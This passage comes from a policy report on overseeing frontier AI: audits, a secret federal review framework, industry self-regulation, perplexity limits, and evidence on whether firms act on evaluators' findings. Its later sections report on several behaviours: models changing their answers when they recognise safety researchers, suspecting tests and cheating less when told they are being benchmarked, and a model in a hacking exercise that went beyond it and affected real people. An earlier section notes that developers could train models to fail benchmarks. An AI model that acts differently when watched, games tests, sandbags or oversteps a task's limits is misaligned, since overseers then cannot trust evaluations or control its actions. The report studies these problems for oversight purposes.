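Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both meet the same commitment and truthfully announce that they had hired an external auditor, even if one audit was much less rigorous than the other.

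Desai also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design. The schedule makes this more likely, because a company that hires an auditor in December and must finish its standards in January may well ask the auditor for advice on them.

She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties before work begins, and an independent check on the quality of their work. Schellman is already accredited, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. That is a reason to be careful about her remedy, but the gap she describes exists regardless of Schellman's commercial interest.

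The industry has begun to fill this gap. Desai cites a joint service from the professional body for American accountants and AIUC, a specialist insurer that also donates to AVERI. The service combines an examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. This would limit how long a finding could stay out of date, though AIUC, too, earns money from the service.

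Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She said they also need measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the problems the testers find. The accord makes the board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, but it gives the auditor no one else to turn to if the committee accepts a weak fix.

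### The federal review of new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a framework within 60 days for reviewing frontier models before release. Developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before its launch. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The framework gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). This fits the administration's general approach, as the president's earlier aims for AI included removing "onerous regulations", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

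The government can stop a release in other ways, however. In June it effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before they became available again. This is likely to influence developers' decisions about whether to volunteer their next models.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers. Under the order, the benchmarking process for that decision may be classified. Officials went through the framework with major AI companies on 4 August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the briefing who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. By their account, the framework covers closed models that are state of the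 art and present a national security risk, but neither criterion is clearly defined. It appears to exclude models whose weights anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

Officials reportedly want to test models as close to launch as possible. Testing then gives them a realistic product to examine, but it comes too late to prevent accidents during development. The framework may help a little with such accidents, because the developer's own staff would reportedly have limited access to the model while the government examines it.

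### Secrecy, security and gaming

There are two good arguments for keeping a benchmark secret. A list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA could show attackers what to attempt, or reveal which weaknesses in American systems the agency knows about. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to fail them, which would keep the model below the threshold without making it safer. Banks create a similar problem when they adjust to a published stress test.

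But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and the government reviews any model that completes 120 of them. If none of the tasks involves attacks on water systems, a model that excels at those could escape review, and an expert on water systems couldn't point out the gap without seeing the tasks. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether officials had updated the threshold or replaced tasks that had become too easy.

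The secrecy also partly affects the wrong people. The large companies at the August briefing have the most reason to game the review, yet they know more about the framework than independent researchers or small competitors do. The tasks may be hidden from them too, which would preserve most of the protection.

A group of 28 organisations from across the political spectrum, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (ARI 2026). They accept that officials may have to withhold some parts, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that sharing these only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

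The letter points towards a sensible compromise. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the threshold, the name of the official who decides and the dates of its benchmark reviews, but keep the tasks secret, much as schools publish a syllabus but not the exam questions. A few outside experts with security clearances could check the secret tasks for gaps. The arguments about attackers and gaming justify hiding the tasks, but they are a much weaker reason to hide how the government makes its decision.

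### A self-regulator paid for by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body to test advanced models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and fines those that break the rules. Fees from the firms fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

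Hassabis wanted the testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". A specialist body could replace an outdated test in weeks, whereas Illinois needs a new law to change its computing threshold. It could also come closer to matching AI company salaries than a government agency can. Because the body would choose the testers, a developer could not choose a lenient one.

The comparison with FINRA is weaker on membership. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If the six signers of the accord shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide about 17% of its budget, more than the 10% or 15% that accounting rules often treat as a threat to an auditor's independence. Brokerage firms that deal with the public also generally have to join FINRA. Unless Congress made membership of the AI body compulsory, a company that disliked a result could leave and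 stop paying fees.

The body might not have to wait for Congress. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that, under the task force's plan, Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Government supervision would then matter a great deal, since the largest developers would otherwise be writing rules for themselves and their smaller competitors.

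Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models instead. Competitors have the necessary skills and a strong incentive to find faults. But they might exaggerate those faults, or test leniently in the hope of the same treatment, and any company would worry about its secrets when handing over an unreleased model.

### Evaluators inside the company and a wait between models

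In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", so that they could verify whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. They could see changes as they happen, so their findings should be less likely to go out of date than those of a yearly audit. But if an evaluator only checks commitments, a company with weak commitments can pass easily, which is also the problem with the auditor in Illinois.

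The "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards warned of becomes more likely if the company can end the arrangement, because an evaluator could lose the job for writing a harsh report. An independent employer would remove that pressure, but not the influence of daily contact with the company's staff.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but he also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

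Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March. With a 90-day wait for evaluators to examine it, the company's researchers could not use the new model until 30 May, but they could continue their work with the older one.

The ninety-day wait works as a safety margin. Like the fixed factor for airliners, it doesn't depend on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. It would also give evaluators time to collect the kind of evidence that METR received only after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It may still be too short for long laboratory trials like the one Anthropic supported.

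Someone would also have to decide when a model is "much stronger" than the last one. If the law left that decision to the developer, the developer could describe a large advance as a series of small ones and never wait.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that big companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, a different worry from Edwards's. Both could be right, since leading developers can cope with embedded evaluators and three-month delays more easily than start-ups can.

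### A limit based on predicting text

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the next limit would then apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and was suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

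A language model gives a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each word or piece of a word). Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of words)

Suppose a model gave the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity was 4. On average, it was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

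As a hypothetical example, the companies might set a limit of 4.0 on an agreed set of texts. A developer would have to show that it could contain a model at that level before training one that scored lower, and the next limit might be 3.8. Developers can calculate this score throughout training, without waiting for a finished product, and it does not run out of questions as an exam does. If an outside body kept the texts secret, developers would find it harder to train on them.

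Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks.

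That last objection is serious for a safety limit, because a model could become far more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same. A developer whose model had a perplexity of 4.0 could stop improving its text prediction and instead use the computing power to train it with rewards for successful hacking. Giving the model new tools or more time on each problem could have a similar effect.

Kaplan's post also casts doubt on the alternative of measuring computing power, as state laws do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations to train than the Illinois threshold of 10^26.

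Perplexity could still serve as one trigger among several. If a model's perplexity fell to the agreed figure, its developer would have to stop and assess it, but a model above the figure would not automatically count as safe. Direct tests of hacking, biology and AI research could trigger the same assessment. A developer would then have to game all the measures to avoid it, though the companies would have more thresholds to agree on and update.

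### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main plans that would turn parts of these proposals into law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would have companies let outside evaluators into their development work, according to Rubio-Licht's September account, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the regulator would judge each advanced model itself, and the developer would need approval before releasing it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require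 limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months. None has passed, and any of them would normally need Trump's signature.

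## Whether companies act on what outside evaluators find

Lawmakers in Illinois and the companies that signed the White House accord expect outside checks to change how AI developers behave. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. They found no specific and proportionate response on the public record to 86% of the significant risks that outsiders had reported.

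### How 1,120 findings became 179

Casper and his colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers narrowed the list in stages, because a company has nothing to fix if a finding is favourable or doesn't identify the model.

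A recent incident can illustrate the stages, although the coding here is this report's own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI published its account on 4 August, and Anthropic responded in October with *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

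| Question | Findings | The AISI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a distinct finding about a frontier model? | 1,120 | Yes |
| Is it an adverse test result about an identifiable model or developer, and a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks? | 211 | Yes; AISI named the model, and several frameworks cover hacking |
| Does it meet the criteria for significant risk, which the researchers set in advance? | 179 | Probably, since the actions reached real people |
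| Has the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation and credited the finding? | 25 yes, 154 no | An assessment alone would not be enough |

Anthropic responded publicly and named AISI, so the attribution is clear. But the Belfer Center researchers count only a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Even a thorough investigation of what went wrong does not count. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its hacking tests, but that would not count either, because the evaluator made the change, not the company. If Anthropic retrained the model and credited AISI's finding, it would count as having acted, provided the change was in proportion to the risk.

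The researchers documented some uptake by policymakers for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

### Repairs the public cannot see

The 86% may overstate the share of risks that companies ignored, because a company may have fixed a fault without telling anyone, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI working with companies to strengthen their safeguards after tests, and a count of public responses could miss much of that work. Companies sometimes have a good reason for silence, since a detailed description of a repair can show attackers where the weakness was.

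The 14% figure could be much too low. If companies had quietly made adequate repairs for half of the 154 findings, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. But an auditor deciding how much margin a company needs can give little weight to a repair that can't be verified, so the study measures something useful even if it understates how much companies do.

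Some companies also had little time to act on what evaluators found. A finding from August 2026 was less than four months old when the study appeared, and retraining a model can take longer than adding a filter.

On the other hand, the 25 documented responses could overstate outside evaluators' influence. A company may already have planned a new filter when the evaluator reported the problem, then credited the evaluator out of courtesy. To show that outside findings cause repairs, researchers would need to compare the reported faults with similar ones that only the company knew about, and outsiders rarely have a list of those.

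The 449 reports may be missing the worst findings, because the sample depends partly on the companies. Companies hold the data, logs and models, so they largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers ran 68% of these evaluations internally, and some of the outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

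In May, six months before the study, OpenAI called outside tests critical in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It said their purpose was to provide "additional evidence" for claims about what models can do and how well safeguards work. That is a reasonable description of an evaluation, but the evidence can go unused indefinitely unless someone has to act on it.

### What other industries require after a finding

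The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that companies would respond more consistently if AI had formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. American rules in the five industries give an idea of what these mechanisms look like:

| Industry | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|
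| Food | The FDA can order a recall if a company refuses to withdraw dangerous food, and can charge the company for a reinspection |
| Drugs | A manufacturer that receives a warning letter normally has 15 working days to explain its corrections, which the FDA then evaluates |
| Energy | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can require a plant operator to explain a violation in writing, with the steps taken and a date for full compliance |
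| Transport | A carmaker must tell owners about a safety defect, repair it free of charge and report its progress to the regulator |
| Finance | The accounting oversight board publishes its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm has not dealt with them within 12 months |

The accounting rule would suit AI rather well. A developer could fix a weakness without revealing it to attackers, but would know that the criticism would become public if the fix was late or inadequate. The rule's twelve-month deadline would be too long, though, because the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

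Existing AI rules provide some ways to follow up on evaluators' findings. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to correct a problem. In Illinois, the auditor must recommend ways to ensure compliance, and the next year's auditor can see whether the developer adopted them. But a university team that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model has no comparable right to an answer, and nobody has to check with that team whether a repair worked.

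Such a duty would probably create little paperwork for companies, even if some findings were mistaken. The study's 179 significant findings came over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. The number might rise once evaluators knew that companies had to answer, but it would have to rise a great deal to trouble firms of this size. The duty could also require companies to answer findings rather than fix the problems. If a company thought a finding was wrong, it could publish its reasons, and a regulator could decide whether they were good enough.

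Verifying a repair is harder, because an outsider needs access to whatever the company has repaired. Most outside evaluators of frontier AI have not had access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), whereas on-site evaluations are common in nuclear power. An evaluator who can only query a public chatbot cannot check whether a company has fixed how it monitors its internal agents, but evaluators placed inside the company, as Amodei has proposed, could.

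### A model that adapts to the person asking

A company can respond only to what the tests reveal. Unlike a dike, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises the tester, which can make the test results inaccurate.

In an August experiment, Transluce gave Claude models the same tasks while changing only the user's identity (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, *User awareness in frontier models*). The model saw the user's email address and a short note with a name and job, much as it might in real use, since Anthropic's coding tool includes a logged-in user's address in what the model reads.

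They used 280 identities in four groups of 70. The first group was famous people in AI, with a focus on safety researchers, and the second was celebrities such as athletes and actors. The third was invented people with the same employers as the famous AI group, to separate the effect of a known name from that of a known organisation. The fourth was invented members of the general public, who served as the baseline.

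Each identity went through about 100 items per task. In one task, the model had to say what it would do in a dilemma and how confident it was that it would actually do it. In one such dilemma, an agent has orders to publish every verified complaint, but one complaint could ruin a small family restaurant. In the other tasks, the model had to estimate its chance of solving very hard questions, grade answers, and handle requests that might be harmful.

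| Measure | Average shift for famous people in AI, compared with the general public |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it said | −1.4 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard question | −1.5 percentage points |
| Grade given to an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence in a dilemma | +4.0 percentage points |

Rates of outright refusal did not change on average. The invented employees produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so an employer's name has some effect by itself.

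The effects were much larger for a few people than on average. One Anthropic researcher's identity lowered the model's confidence in its own actions by 5.0 points. Safety researchers, who might well test a model, made up only 23 of the 280 identities but eight of the ten with the largest overall effect. When Zhong and colleagues tried the Anthropic researcher's identity on 24 models from six families, reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users for 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant for 16.

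This shift biases an auditor's results. Suppose an auditor uses a model to grade a product's answers, with a pass mark of 7.0. The answers average 7.05 when the request appears to come from an ordinary person. With the average shift, they would average 6.94 if it appeared to come from a famous AI researcher, and the product would fail. Grading ten times as many answers would make both averages more precise but would not remove the gap between them.

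The auditor can estimate the bias by running the same items under the audit team's identity and under several ordinary ones, and can then add the difference to the allowance for error. The auditor has to make a new estimate for each model. In a repeat of the experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again produced most of the largest shifts, but the Anthropic researcher fell from first place to 45th. Detailed marking guides can also help. Three of the four tested closed the gap in grades, but the longest did not.

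The experiment is limited evidence here because it mostly recorded what models said about themselves or about other answers, not how they performed on critical work. The researchers also tried several tasks first and expanded those that showed an effect. Tasks with more objective answers, such as judging whether a model had cheated, tended to show no effect, so the bias may be small in a test with a clear right answer.

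Auditors can't count on a model's written reasoning to reveal the bias. In the comparison across model families, the user's identity appeared in 30% of the written reasoning from the older Claude Opus 4.5 but in less than 3% of that from the latest Claude and GPT models, whose answers still shifted. Transluce's Steinhardt told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

### When a model suspects a test

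A model can also recognise that it is being tested. AISI examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). AISI's researchers had warned in May that oversight was likely to become harder, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

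A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. It might do so in 96% of real conversations too and behave equally well in all of them, in which case the test results would still be a fair guide. The problem is that the auditor doesn't know whether this is true.

Suppose an auditor puts a model through 1,000 situations that invite misbehaviour and sees none. If n of those runs are informative, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n. Runs in which the model behaves well only because it suspects a test don't count towards n, because they give no information about its behaviour elsewhere.

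| Share of runs in which suspicion guarantees good behaviour | Informative runs | Highest failure rate the test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 96% | 40 | 7.2% |

The last row shows the worst case, not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves. Still, the same clean result could support a limit of 0.3% or one 24 times as high, depending on an assumption that the test doesn't check.

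The 43% comes from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which is discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. These figures are closer to what an auditor needs than AISI's 96%, because they concern choices and not just thoughts. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Nobody can turn the 43% into an allowance without that information.

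*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much less a model cheats when told it is being tested. The task was designed to tempt the model into cheating. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous model, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. The task was also an obvious trap even without the added sentence, so these rates don't show how the models behave in ordinary work.

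If the result holds up, it is a problem for anyone who bases a margin on past errors, as the EU Code of Practice asks its signatories to do. An auditor who knew only Fable 5.1's results would have concluded that a warning barely matters and multiplied a measured rate by 57/53. For Fable 5.2, that correction raises 7% to only 7.5%, while the rate without the warning was 34%. The same suspicion could affect tests of ability, and the allowance for weak elicitation would then have to cover its effect.

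Auditors can make their tests more realistic. UK AISI used Petri, Anthropic's testing framework, to build a tool that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models considered that they might be under test substantially less often with this tool than with Petri. This makes more runs informative, but newer models may learn to recognise the better imitation too.

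After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A company therefore can't dismiss an adverse finding merely because its model thought the victims weren't real. Auditors should also be slower to accept a clean result from a model that suspected a test.

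This complicates any duty to recheck repairs. An evaluator might report that a model cheats in 34% of runs, then measure 7% after the company retrains it. The fall may not mean the repair worked, because peralice produced the same fall without any retraining. The evaluator would have to repeat the check with tasks the company has never seen and compare the results with records of what the model does for real customers.
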